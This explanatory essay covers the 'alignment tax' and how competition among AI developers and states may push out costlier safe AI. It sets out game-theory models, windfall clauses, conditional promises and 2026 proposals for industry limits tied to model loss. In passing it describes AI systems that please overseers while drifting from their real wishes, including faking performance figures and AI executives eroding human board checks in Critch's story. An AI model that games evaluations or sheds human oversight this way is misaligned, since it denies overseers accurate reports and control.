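# Keeping cheaper unsafe AI from displacing safe AI: the coordination problem

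## Why a cheaper unsafe AI can displace a safe one

AI safety is the work of building and running AI systems so that they do not cause serious harm, whether through accident, misuse or the pursuit of aims that nobody intended. Developers must pay for testing, extra computing and staff. The work may also delay a finished system's release by months, and the released system may refuse tasks it could have done. The literature calls this extra cost the "alignment tax" or "safety tax". Alignment is the part of safety that deals with getting an AI system to do what people intend. The EA Forum, a discussion site, defines the tax as any extra cost of an aligned system compared with an unaligned one. A more neutral name is the "cost premium", meaning the extra money, lost performance or delay involved in making a system safe rather than unsafe.

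Safety is a matter of degree, but a system counts as safe here if its developer took enough precautions to keep the risk of catastrophe low. Such a system can compete with those of careless rivals if the precautions add little expense or delay and barely limit what it can do. If the burden is large, developers who skip the precautions can charge less, offer more or release earlier, and users, revenue and eventually power may shift to unsafe systems. A single careful developer can do little to prevent this displacement. Preventing it takes coordination, meaning an arrangement by which rivals all take precautions that none of them would take alone.

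### Christiano's argument

Alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave an influential statement of the problem in his essay *Directions and desiderata for AI alignment*. He notes that it is easy to avoid building an unsafe AI, since one can build a spreadsheet instead, and that the important question is how much one has to give up for safety.

If every known way of keeping an AI system under reliable control makes it slower, more expensive or less capable, developers and users have to trade efficiency against control, and they will not all make the same choice. By default, the most efficient systems will come from whoever accepts the largest risk of catastrophe (or, Christiano adds, from people who would welcome an unaligned AI). If one developer accepts these drawbacks alone, somebody else still builds the dangerous system, and the careful developer falls behind. So nobody can rely on an uncompetitive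 control technique unilaterally.

Christiano expects society to be able and willing to give up some resources for reliable control. But the more resources control takes, the more anyone gains by skipping it, and the harder coordination becomes. He wants researchers to make coordination as easy as they can, so he counts an alignment technique as successful if the share of resources it consumes falls towards zero as AI systems grow more powerful. He sets such a strict standard partly because people can tell fairly easily whether a technique is roughly competitive, but they struggle to estimate how far an uncompetitive one will fall short and tend to be too optimistic.

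Markets do not normally reward the most dangerous product. Drug companies gain from reaching the market early, for example, but they do not generally compete by cutting safety. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) attribute this to regulation, liability and wary customers. They expect these to restrain AI companies less. Buyers cannot inspect a complex model, just as airline passengers cannot inspect aviation software, and the damage from a large enough disaster would exceed anything the company responsible could pay. Their analysis also assumes at least a moderate advantage in being first, and companies would face less pressure to cut precautions if that advantage were small. They concede that the assumption may be wrong, since companies that enter a market late often do better than the pioneers.

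### What a premium does to a seller

If a service sells for 1.00 and costs an unsafe provider 0.50 to supply, that provider keeps 0.50 per sale. A safe provider whose costs are 10 per cent higher spends 0.55 and keeps 0.45, so it has less to reinvest than its rival but can stay in business. At double the unsafe provider's cost, it only breaks even. At ten times the cost, it spends 5.00 to earn 1.00 and loses 4.00 on every sale.

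The extra 10 per cent looks harmless only while the price stays at 1.00. Askell and colleagues note that price wars often push prices close to the cost of supplying one more unit. If the unsafe provider cuts its price to 0.52, it still earns 0.02 per sale, while a safe provider that matches the price loses 0.03. Jan Leike, then head of a safety team at OpenAI, similarly warned in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* that in a competitive market even a 10 per cent premium might be prohibitive in the long run, particularly for models that customers reach through a programming interface, where switching supplier is easy.

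A developer may also be able to limit a very large premium to a small part of the work. *Can the safety tax be highly concentrated* describes a hypothetical case in which a system that costs 100 times as much is used only for the one action in a thousand that could lead to catastrophe. Average cost then rises by just under 10 per cent, and the safe provider in the example again spends about 0.55. This saving is possible only if someone can recognise the dangerous actions in advance and the cheap system is harmless on everything else.

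### Money, performance and time

In *Three kinds of competitiveness*, Daniel Kokotajlo (2020) distinguishes three ways an AI system can be competitive. It is performance-competitive if it does the relevant tasks about as well as its rivals, cost-competitive if it costs no more to build or run, and date-competitive if its developers can finish it before its rivals or not much later. He illustrates these with possible futures, not forecasts, in which different kinds of competitiveness decide the outcome.

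In one of Kokotajlo's three scenarios, a single project's system crosses a threshold, improves very rapidly and gives its owners control of the future. Timing decides the outcome, so a rival system that is twice as capable at half the price loses if it takes 100 days longer to build. In the second, billions of AI agents gradually take over the economy across several decades. Arriving early hardly matters, and the designs with the best mix of cost and performance spread. In the third, powerful factions struggle for almost a decade, each relying on AI advisers. Each faction wants the most capable adviser it can get and cares much less about the price. The slow economic scenario leaves time to get alignment right, but it also leaves time for small differences in cost and performance to affect which designs spread. Kokotajlo ends up hoping for something in between.

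Leike's division runs along similar lines, from the side of a developer's budget:

- A performance tax is ability that the aligned model lacks compared with an unaligned one.
- A development tax is the spending on researchers, computing and human feedback.
- A time-to-deployment tax is the time it takes to turn a freshly trained model into one aligned enough to release.

He also shows how to turn lost performance into money, by counting the extra computing that the aligned model needs at run time to recover it. If the model must attempt every task twice and keep the better answer, the tax is 100 per cent. If it needs four attempts on one task in ten, average computing rises by 30 per cent. (Leike gives 40, because he counts all four attempts as extra, including the one that the model would have made anyway.)

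A performance tax in this form applies to every sale, like the additional 0.05 in the example above. Development spending mostly does not grow with the size of the model, so a big seller can spread it over many sales. Spending 10 million adds only 0.01 to each of a billion sales. Delay loses the revenue that the unaligned model would have earned in the meantime, and when competition is decided by release date, the delayed developer can lose everything.

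A large alignment tax can be acceptable when the system doesn't have to compete in a market. Leike gives the example of using AI to do alignment research. If the computing for that research would otherwise cost 1 per cent of what the next model costs to develop, a 1,000 per cent tax raises it only to 11 per cent. He thinks a tenfold or even hundredfold performance tax could be acceptable there, depending on the numbers. Delay still matters, because the research has to keep up with the models.

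How long the premium lasts also matters. *Safety tax functions* contrasts a problem that developers solve once, after which they can stop paying, with safety work that takes a constant share of resources forever. It treats both as special cases of a tax that varies with the technology's capability. An arrangement between rivals has to last a few years in the first case and indefinitely in the second.

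### The game between rivals

Game theory is the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. In its best-known example, the prisoner's dilemma, two players can each cooperate or defect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) defines the game by the order of four payoffs. The highest is the temptation payoff for defecting against a cooperator, followed by the reward for mutual cooperation, the punishment for mutual defection, and the sucker's payoff for cooperating while the other defects. Each player therefore does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but when both defect, both end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

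In a stag hunt, the reward for mutual cooperation exceeds the temptation, which is the payoff for defecting while the other player cooperates. Two hunters can bring down a stag together, or each can settle for a hare alone. Each does best to hunt the stag only if his partner will too. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are therefore both stable once they start.

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) show how the same race can be either game. Two countries are trying to build AI that can replace human thinking on most or all economic and military tasks. The first to succeed gets *A* and the other gets *B*. If either speeds up by neglecting precautions, both suffer an expected harm *c*. If only one country is careful, it finishes first with probability *x*, which is below one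 half and falls as safety causes more delay. With illustrative values of 10 for *A*, 2 for *B* and 2 for *c*, one country's payoffs are as follows.

| Own choice, rival's choice | Usual name | Short delay (*x* = 0.4) | Long delay (*x* = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, safe | Reward | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Unsafe, safe | Temptation | 4.8 | 7.2 |
| Unsafe, unsafe | Punishment | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Safe, unsafe | Sucker's payoff | 3.2 | 0.8 |

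With the short delay, the race is a stag hunt in which a country facing a careful rival gets 6.0 if it is careful and 4.8 if it is hasty. Changing only the premium, so that the delay is long, makes haste better whatever the rival does: a hasty country gets 7.2 rather than 6.0 against a careful rival, and 4.0 rather than 0.8 against a hasty one. Both countries therefore cut their precautions and end up with 4.0 each, when they could have had 6.0. In general, the race is a prisoner's dilemma when (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) is greater than *c*, that is, when the advantage from haste outweighs the shared harm.

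Even the stag hunt requires some trust. Askell and colleagues use the rule that a player cooperates when cooperating has the higher expected value, given how likely the other is to cooperate. For the payoffs above, the required confidence that the other will cooperate is (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) divided by *c*, which is 40 per cent when *x* is 0.4 and 80 per cent when *x* is 0.3. When *x* is below 0.25, no amount of trust is enough. These figures illustrate Christiano's last step, that a rising premium makes cooperation fragile well before it makes cooperation irrational.

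Greater danger has the opposite effect, because it raises *c*. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, uses a simpler model in which each side either builds a superhuman AI or holds off. If catastrophe would be nine times as bad as victory would be good, a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe is enough to turn the race into a stag hunt, where the main difficulty is assuring each side that the other is complying. But such thresholds depend on what each player believes. A developer that thinks the danger is slight faces a prisoner's dilemma even if its rival sees a stag hunt, and a rival that knows this has little reason to hold off.

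If safety also costs more money, careful players pay that premium even when everyone is careful. In the short-delay example, a premium of 1.5 lowers the payoff from mutual care to 4.5, below the 4.8 a player gets by being hasty while the other is careful. This makes the game a prisoner's dilemma. A premium of 2.5 lowers the payoff from mutual care to 3.5, below the 4.0 from mutual haste. Game theorists call this a deadlock, and the players have no wish for an agreement. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses payoffs of this kind in each round, and mutual safety becomes the better course only once the accumulated risk from unsafe play can exceed about 13 per cent.

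An outcome that suits the two players may be bad for other people. Economists call a harm that falls on outsiders an externality. A faulty brake, for example, endangers pedestrians as well as the person who bought the car. The *c* in the table covers only what the two rivals would suffer. If most of the damage from an AI disaster fell on third parties, two developers could be in a deadlock, where both are content to race, even though the public would gladly have paid for both to be careful.

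When there are many players, each can also free-ride by enjoying the safety that others pay for. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates free-riding with a public goods game. Suppose ten developers have 1 unit each, and whatever they contribute to a common fund triples in value and is then shared equally among all ten. If all contribute, each ends with 3. A developer who holds back while the other nine contribute ends with 3.7. Each is therefore tempted to hold back, but if all do, each ends with 1.

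### Who has to coordinate

Developers are the obvious parties to a safety agreement. Askell and colleagues point out that companies can agree on a level of precaution and still compete in research and development. The researchers expect agreement to be hardest between close frontrunners, who have the most to gain by cheating.

An agreement among developers can fail if a supplier stays outside it, because customers can switch to that supplier. OpenAI launched its image generator DALL·E 2 with conservative restrictions that also blocked some legitimate uses. Leike observes that Stable Diffusion and Midjourney launched with fewer restrictions and were more widely adopted, though he grants that the products differed in other ways. Christiano said on the podcast AXRP (2021) that if handing work to AI is by far the most efficient way to get it done, people with general misgivings about AI may have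 no good way to opt out. A firm that declines the cheaper system risks losing out to competitors that use it.

States can enforce rules on developers and customers within their borders, though Christiano considers even that a serious problem. But states also compete with one another. A country that holds back its own AI industry out of caution risks being overtaken by a less cautious one, and companies can move to wherever the rules are lighter.

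People who accept that a premium can have these effects still disagree about the remedy. Some would shrink the premium until safe systems can win customers without help. Others would put developers under common rules, by mutual promise or by law. A third group would bind states through an international agreement. A fourth wants a careful developer or country to get ahead and stay ahead, so that it can take precautions and deter its rivals. A fifth rejects coordinated restraint because they think it would fail or do more harm than it prevented.

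## The case for making safety cheap

Shrinking the premium needs less agreement between rivals than the other remedies, because researchers can start on it without anyone's consent. According to the EA Forum's entry *Alignment tax*, they can either make existing AI methods easier to align or speed up work on methods that are already easy to align.

Reducing the delay that safety work causes helps even if some delay remains. In the two-country race above, raising a careful country's chance of beating a hasty rival from 30 to 40 per cent halves the confidence it needs in that rival's restraint. If better methods shorten the delay further and raise the chance to 45 per cent, the required confidence halves again, to 20 per cent. Pledges and treaties have to provide this confidence, so they can be weaker when technical work has shortened the delay.

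Christiano works on the technical side but thinks coordination is a good project that more people should take up. He says he chose technical work because it might succeed even if coordination fails, and because, if the technical work fails, convincing evidence of the difficulty would help persuade AI developers to coordinate. Other alignment researchers care less about the extra cost of safe AI. In the AXRP interview with Filan, Christiano said his focus on competitiveness was probably the biggest difference between him and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and prominent writer on AI risk.

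### A cost that shrinks as a share

Christiano's standard requires the cost of safety to be sublinear, meaning that it grows more slowly than the total resources that go into an AI system, so its share of the total falls towards zero. He counts both alignment research and the extra computing needed to run the system towards this cost. The table compares a cost fixed at 10 per cent of the total with two sublinear costs, one that grows with the square root of the total and one that does not grow at all.

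| Total spent on the system | Fixed percentage | Square root | Flat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 (10%) | 10 (10%) | 10 (10%) |
| 10,000 | 1,000 (10%) | 100 (1%) | 10 (0.1%) |
| 1,000,000 | 100,000 (10%) | 1,000 (0.1%) | 10 (0.001%) |

In the square-root column, spending on safety still rises a hundredfold, but the share of the budget a developer saves by skipping it falls from a tenth to a thousandth. If safety instead takes a fixed percentage of the budget, a careless developer saves a tenth however powerful the systems become. The standard concerns the long run, though, so a method could meet it and still be expensive in the few years that decide a race.

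A method meets the standard only if it doesn't need much more data or computing, doesn't need special engineering for each new use, and lets developers use whatever techniques work best. *Directions and desiderata for AI alignment* adds that a method which breaks down as models improve needs constant repair, and it is hard to predict how much work that will take.

Christiano has sketched how training might come close to this. Suppose that people, helped by AI assistants, can judge an AI system's actions carefully but at great expense, while a crude measure such as money earned is almost free. The developer trains on the crude score *R* for every action. For a small random fraction *ε* of actions, the developer also obtains the careful score *A* and adds a correction of (*A* − *R*)/*ε*. The correction averages *A* − *R* across all actions, so the system's average reward is the same as if people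 had judged every action.

If a careful judgment costs 100 times as much as an ordinary training step, and the developer buys one every 1,000 steps, training costs rise by 10 per cent. But using so few judgments makes training noisy. Each correction is multiplied by 1,000 to make up for the steps without one, so a difference of 0.01 between the crude and careful scores becomes a correction of 10. The crude score must therefore already be close to the careful one, or the developer has to train a second model to predict the difference between them. The scheme also assumes that the judges can recognise everything that matters about an action at least as well as the system can.

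Nobody has shown that the cost of alignment must be sublinear. Christiano guesses that it is, but he also finds a proportional cost plausible and has said that obstacles in his own approach might one day yield an argument for one.

### Safety that improves the product

Some safety methods may have a negative alignment tax, meaning that they make an AI system more useful as well as safer. *The case for a negative alignment tax* argues that a significant positive tax, which people have traditionally expected, looks increasingly unlikely. It reports a survey of over a hundred grant-funded alignment researchers, of whom about 65 per cent disagreed that advancing AI capabilities and doing alignment research are mutually exclusive goals. The survey recorded opinions about research strategy and didn't measure the tax itself. A familiar example of a method that may have a negative tax is reinforcement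 learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and developers train it towards the answers those people prefer. This can make a chatbot less toxic and better at following instructions, so a company has reason to use it even if it isn't concerned about catastrophe.

But customers pay only for improvements they can notice. In the interview with Filan, Christiano compares a misaligned AI system to an employee who cares only about the next performance review. An employer who catches the employee faking a week's figures can start judging the work by the month. The employee then behaves better, and the employer gets more value, but the employee still cares only about the review. Developers could profitably fix AI systems in this way for years without solving the underlying problem.

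### Sharing and subsidising safety methods

If one developer publishes a safety method, its rivals need not pay to invent it. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, makes this part of what he calls a "Race to the Top" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He hopes a company that builds carefully can draw its competitors into doing the same.

Companies have some reason to share safety research, since a disaster at one would hurt the whole industry, but they also have reasons to hold back. *On closed-door AI safety research* calls it "safety hoarding" when a company delays publishing important safety work for commercial gain, for instance in marketing or in dealings with regulators. The paper suggests that more innocent causes, such as the time it takes to write up results, probably explain most unpublished work. Either way, teams duplicate one another's efforts, and a company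 may push ahead without a safety technique that another already has. This conflicts with the hope for safety methods that improve products, because companies have the most reason to keep those methods to themselves.

Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, warns that the risk of US antitrust scrutiny may deter companies that want to work together from pooling resources or testing models jointly, even when the benefit can be shown.

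Openness about safety can also reveal a company's progress. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a laboratory that can warn others of a dangerous capability only once it has evidence of it. The warning therefore hints at how far the laboratory has got, and a rival may respond by making its next research investment sooner. Advanced laboratories have more to lose from this and withhold warnings more often. In one of the model's outcomes, paying laboratories to report produces more warnings but also makes each warning more likely to speed up the rival. The model covers only warnings, but a published safety method could have a similar effect if it only made sense for a very advanced system.

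Governments can pay for shared safety methods that companies leave unfunded because each hopes the others will pay. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2025) applies similar reasoning to countries, which may benefit from safety research that other countries paid for.

Publication and research grants remove the cost of inventing a safety method, but each developer that adopts it must still accept any drawbacks of using it, such as slower answers or a month's delay to release. Careful developers may then adopt every new precaution while careless ones ignore them all, which would widen the gap between them. A government could subsidise the running costs as well, though a subsidy may also change how hard the recipient races, a question that Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager have modelled.

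### Customers, insurers and recruits

Competition can raise spending on safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a company that supplies a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies whose chatbots could embarrass them by giving unqualified legal advice. A firm's cost for each unit it sells is *a* + *b*/*n*^*β*, where *n* is the amount of safety training data and *b*/*n*^*β* is the part that more data reduces. If *β* is one half, a firm has to quadruple its data to halve that part.

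In Tsoy's model, a travel agency that invests in safety pays for fewer accidents, and its lower costs also let it take sales from its rivals. The agencies therefore generally invest more than would maximise their joint profit. The supplier of their language model may invest too little, because its fees capture only part of what its safety work is worth to the agencies.

This is encouraging for everyday faults, but Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risks. Tsoy also assumes that extra safety training never makes the AI less useful, so in the model an unsafe supplier cannot offer a more useful product by cutting that training.

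Insurers could strengthen the demand for reliability by charging careful firms less for cover. They need a record of past accidents to set such prices, and enough money to pay the claims. They may have both for ordinary chatbot errors, but they would have no record to use in pricing an unprecedented catastrophe, and the losses could exceed their reserves.

Amodei thinks recruits also strongly influence AI companies. When people join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he reports that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He says customers sometimes have the same effect. This is his own company's strategy, and he no longer considers it enough. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he also called for slower growth in AI capabilities, partly because AI had begun to speed up its own development.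 In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei asserts, rather than argues, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

### How small the premium has to be

Christiano argues for a strict standard partly because it is hard to predict how far a method will fall short. He suspects that many designs with seemingly minor inefficiencies will prove completely impractical. This difficulty is also a reason not to rely entirely on keeping the premium for safety low.

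He doesn't think the premium has to be zero, and has said that society could probably cope if aligned AI cost 10 per cent more, or maybe even twice as much. If researchers aim for zero and fail, they will at least know better how much coordination to prepare for. But they may find out late, when developers are already waiting to use the systems. Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, suspects that the strictest form of the target is impossible and that aligned systems will need a significant head start.

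Even a small premium can decide the outcome of a very intense contest. In the earlier price war, a 10 per cent premium made the safe provider lose money at a price of 0.52. With a 2 per cent premium, its costs are 0.51 and it earns 0.01 per sale at that price. The unsafe provider can still drive it out by charging 0.505, but then earns only 0.005 per sale instead of 0.02. A smaller premium makes undercutting less profitable but still possible. It gives less protection in a race where the first to finish takes everything.

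Developers may also need more time, which funding alone cannot provide. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies racing through the period in which AI goes from automating the engineering of AI systems to surpassing human scientists in every field. In the main scenario, this period lasts 18 months, each company uses 5 per cent of its computing for safety, and the chance of catastrophe is 75 per cent. Raising the safety share to 25 per cent at every company lowers that chance to 53.6 per cent. A rule on research effort that applies to all three companies extends the period to 69 months and lowers the chance of catastrophe to 4.1 per cent.

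The difference comes largely from diminishing returns. Gan assumes that half of the original rate of safety learning needs no dedicated computing and that the other half grows with the square root of the computing used. Five times the computing makes learning only about 1.6 times as fast, while the common rule gives the companies almost four times as long to learn. These figures are assumptions rather than estimates. The 75 per cent comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The main scenario also holds constant the productivity of safety research, which a breakthrough in cheap safety methods would raise.

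### Critch and Christiano on competition between aligned systems

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, argues that competition can produce a catastrophe even when AI systems largely do what their owners ask. In one of his stories, companies hand their management over to AI, and the most automated ones trade with each other until they need nothing from anyone else. At first the AI chief executives regularly check their decisions with human boards. The checks slow a company down, so its board tells the AI to skip more of them, and rival boards do the same. Every board wishes the others would stop, but they never reach an agreement. The companies eventually use up things that people need and machines do not, such as farmland and drinking water.

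Critch concludes that one more researcher would do more good by working on how AI-run companies and countries can bargain with each other than by making alignment cheaper. He grants that cheaper alignment would make the boards' trade-off less tempting.

Christiano replies that the machines in this story are badly misaligned. He sees an AI that keeps its board content from day to day, while drifting away from what the board really wants, as a central example of the problem alignment research should solve. An aligned company could automate and invest as hard as any other and still give the proceeds to its shareholders, because competition forces it to produce efficiently but doesn't determine what it ultimately does with its wealth.

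He adds that preserving human values seems to sacrifice very little efficiency, even over cosmic stretches of time, and cites an argument by the researcher Carl Shulman. Shulman imagines two civilisations spreading through space, one that wants to create happy lives and one that wants only to expand. The first can expand almost as fast as the second and start creating happy lives once it has reached the last accessible galaxies. Its probes need only carry some extra instructions, which might slow them by a trillionth, leaving them a hundredth of a light-year behind after 10 billion light-years.

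Critch accepts that the long-run cost is tiny, but he worries about the early period, when many AI developers are competing and those that ignore human values may quickly get ahead. Shulman answered that a handful of powers could force a slowdown, and would want to if their AI advisers were honest about the danger. He thought they could bear a large safety tax and still stay ahead of smaller rivals, unless AI let small countries and companies catch up first. Critch replied that he saw at least a 10 per cent chance that, within this century, two or more cultures would gradually relax control of their technology until humanity died out.

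Much of the disagreement depends on how much work the checks that the boards skip would take. If a small team can check an AI chief executive in a couple of days, the system needs only light correction, and competition stops the boards from providing it. If a check takes a large fraction of the effort that training took, the AI was far from aligned to begin with, and easier ways of checking it would remove much of the boards' reason to skip the checks.

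## The case for common rules among developers, by agreement or by law

In Critch's story, every board wishes the others would go back to checking their AI chief executives. Supporters of common rules want to make that happen. They argue that the extra cost of safety displaces a careful seller only if some other seller can avoid it. In the earlier price war, the unsafe provider could cut its price to 0.52 because its costs were only 0.50. If every provider must take the same precautions, which raise costs to 0.55, none can sell at 0.52 for long. Customers pay a little more and some buy less, but no provider loses business to a careless competitor.

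Under common rules, safe AI can cost a fair amount more than unsafe AI without being displaced, as long as the rules cover every serious competitor and someone catches violators. Companies could agree on such rules themselves, or a government could impose them.

### What makes companies cooperate

Askell and colleagues list five conditions that make AI companies more likely to take precautions in the expectation that others will too. One is that companies trust each other to do so. The other four are that companies gain a lot when all are careful, lose a lot when all are careless, lose little by being careful alone, and gain little by being careless alone. They suggest that companies correct harmful misconceptions about AI development, collaborate on shared research and engineering problems, open more of their work to oversight, and reward those that follow safety standards. For instance,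 joint research increases what everyone gains from cooperating, and oversight gives each company reason to trust the others.

They also note that the race may have no finishing line, with companies competing indefinitely to stay ahead. That could make agreements easier to keep, because companies could respond later if a rival broke one. Suppose the payoffs of the long-delay race recurred every year. A company that broke an agreement would get 7.2 rather than 6.0 in the first year, a gain of 1.2. If its rival then stopped being careful too, the company would get 4.0 rather than 6.0 in each later year, a loss of 2.0 a year. A race that ends with one winner has no later years, so the company would not face those losses.

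In its 2018 charter, OpenAI said it was concerned about a late race to build artificial general intelligence, which it defined as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. It promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project that shared its values and came close to building such a system first. It left the details to case-by-case agreements, but suggested that a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

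A leading company that believes OpenAI's promise to assist a careful leader can use its lead to take precautions without fearing that OpenAI will overtake it. But OpenAI decides for itself whether the leader is careful enough and how close it is to success, and two companies that are nearly level may each think they are ahead. The promise also doesn't cover a careless leader.

### Sharing the prize

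Another way to ease the race between developers is to reduce what the losers lose. In 2020 Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, concerned mainly with fairness, proposed a windfall clause, under which AI developers promise to give a large share of any extremely large profits to good causes. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, examined whether it would also make developers more careful.

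In their model, which extends one by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, each company has a capability, meaning how fast it could go without precautions. It chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1, which is the chance of avoiding disaster if that company wins. Precautions slow a company down, so the winner is whoever has the highest capability minus safety. A safe victory is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival wins safely, the loser gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is called "enmity". An enmity of 0.8 means a company considers a rival's safe victory 80 per cent as bad as a disaster.

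Suppose the leader is ahead by *Δ* in capability and both companies know it. To overtake, the runner-up must choose a safety level at least *Δ* below the leader's level, *s*, which gives it a payoff of at most *s* − *Δ*. If it concedes, it gets (1 − *e*)*s*. Conceding is at least as good as overtaking when *s* is no higher than *Δ*/*e*, so this is the highest safety level the leader can choose without giving the runner-up a reason to overtake. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.8, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.375, and the chance of disaster is 62.5 per cent.

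Now suppose the winner must give away a share *τ* of the prize, and both companies consider this use of the money only 20 per cent as bad as a disaster (*d* = 0.2). The clause then multiplies enmity by (1 − *τ*)/(1 − *τd*), and the model gives these results for the same two companies.

| Share given away | Enmity after the clause | Chance of disaster | Leader's payoff | Runner-up's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
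| None | 0.80 | 62.5% | 0.38 | 0.08 |
| 50% | 0.44 | 32.5% | 0.61 | 0.34 |
| 70% | 0.28 | 0% | 0.86 | 0.62 |

Even the leader does better by giving away most of the prize, because it is then much more likely to survive to enjoy the rest. This result depends on which causes receive the money. If both companies dislike the donations as much as they dislike a rival's victory, a 50 per cent share lowers the chance of disaster only to 55 per cent and cuts the leader's payoff to 0.27, so the leader would refuse to sign.

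Bova and colleagues find that companies have more reason to sign the clause when the race is more dangerous, and that learning who is ahead rarely makes them want to leave. One advantage of the clause is that a court only has to establish the profits and where they went, not how safe a rival's system is. But O'Keefe and colleagues warned that a company with such a windfall might be powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings against it. Bova and colleagues' model assumes that a disaster would be equally bad for all the companies and that they know how likely it is. A company that underestimates the danger has less reason to sign.

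### Promises that depend on rivals

Bova and colleagues have the clause take effect only if every competitor signs. Companies can attach the same condition to other precautions, so that none of them risks being careful alone. A company might, for example, promise six months of testing before each release if four named rivals do the same.

In the long-delay race, a country that is careful while its rival is hasty gets only 0.8. It can instead sign a promise to be careful only if its rival signs too. If the rival refuses, the promise lapses and both get 4.0, as they would have anyway. If the rival signs, both get 6.0. Signing therefore can't leave a country worse off and may leave it better off, even though the underlying game is a prisoner's dilemma. Such a promise doesn't help in a deadlock, where both countries prefer mutual haste to mutual care.

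After both have signed, each could still get 7.2 by cheating in secret, so the promise needs inspection and a penalty. If the promise takes effect only once every rival has signed, any one of them can also release all the others by refusing. The companies could instead let it take effect once the owners of, say, 90 per cent of the industry's computing power have signed, but then they would face competition from the rest.

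Another objection is that a conditional promise gives a company an excuse to do nothing. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said no company should let its safety depend on what its rivals do. Conditional promises are compatible with this view if companies keep an unconditional minimum and make only the more expensive precautions conditional. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, took a similar position in September 2026, when he hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become commonplace until the industry had shared safety standards, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*.

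### OpenAI's proposal for shared limits

In November 2026 Pachocki suggested what those standards might measure. His essay *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) proposes that AI companies compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Models read text in short pieces called tokens. If a model gives probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on up to *p*ₙ to the *n* tokens that actually come next, then

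perplexity = exp[−(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ)/*n*].

A model that gives one correct token a probability of 1/2 and the next a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 4. Its average uncertainty is the same as in a choice between four equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity is better, and a perfect predictor would score 1.

Researchers usually work with the logarithm of perplexity, called the cross-entropy loss, or simply the loss. OpenAI measures it on its internal source code, according to the German site KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexität messen* (2026). Stanciuc reports losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the basis of the first ChatGPT, and under 0.8 for OpenAI's newest models. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity has fallen from about 2.7 to 2.2.

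Pachocki wants developers to commit to common limits based on perplexity and other measurements. They would not cross a limit until they had reached a concrete milestone in their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour. Reuters' *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (2026) reports that he thinks this is urgent because AI could help produce fundamental advances in training methods as soon as 2027, and capabilities might then improve faster than monitoring.

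Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, took up the idea a week later in *People must remain in control of the future*. They want limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. These limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable. They argue that the rules must be shared so that cautious companies do not fall behind. But they do not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke it, as Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

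Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed OpenAI's figures and published Anthropic's own, but he sees three drawbacks to using loss as a limit.

Loss describes a model only as it is at the end of pretraining, the stage in which it learns to predict text. Developers then use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good results, to teach it to solve problems and write code. Kaplan's main example, given in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026), compares the loss of four OpenAI models with their scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many tests.

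| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's curve hardly moves between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. A limit just below GPT-4's loss would have allowed nearly all the company's progress in that time.

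Kaplan's second objection is that a developer can easily evade the limit. It can change how it trains a model so that the loss looks worse but the model is no weaker, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). Even honest companies are hard to compare, because each measures loss on its own data and divides text into tokens in its own way.

The third is that companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning if rules restricted only pretraining. Kaplan thinks reinforcement learning carries a greater risk of misalignment. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic has evidence that flaws in its reinforcement learning tasks contributed to some recent incidents.

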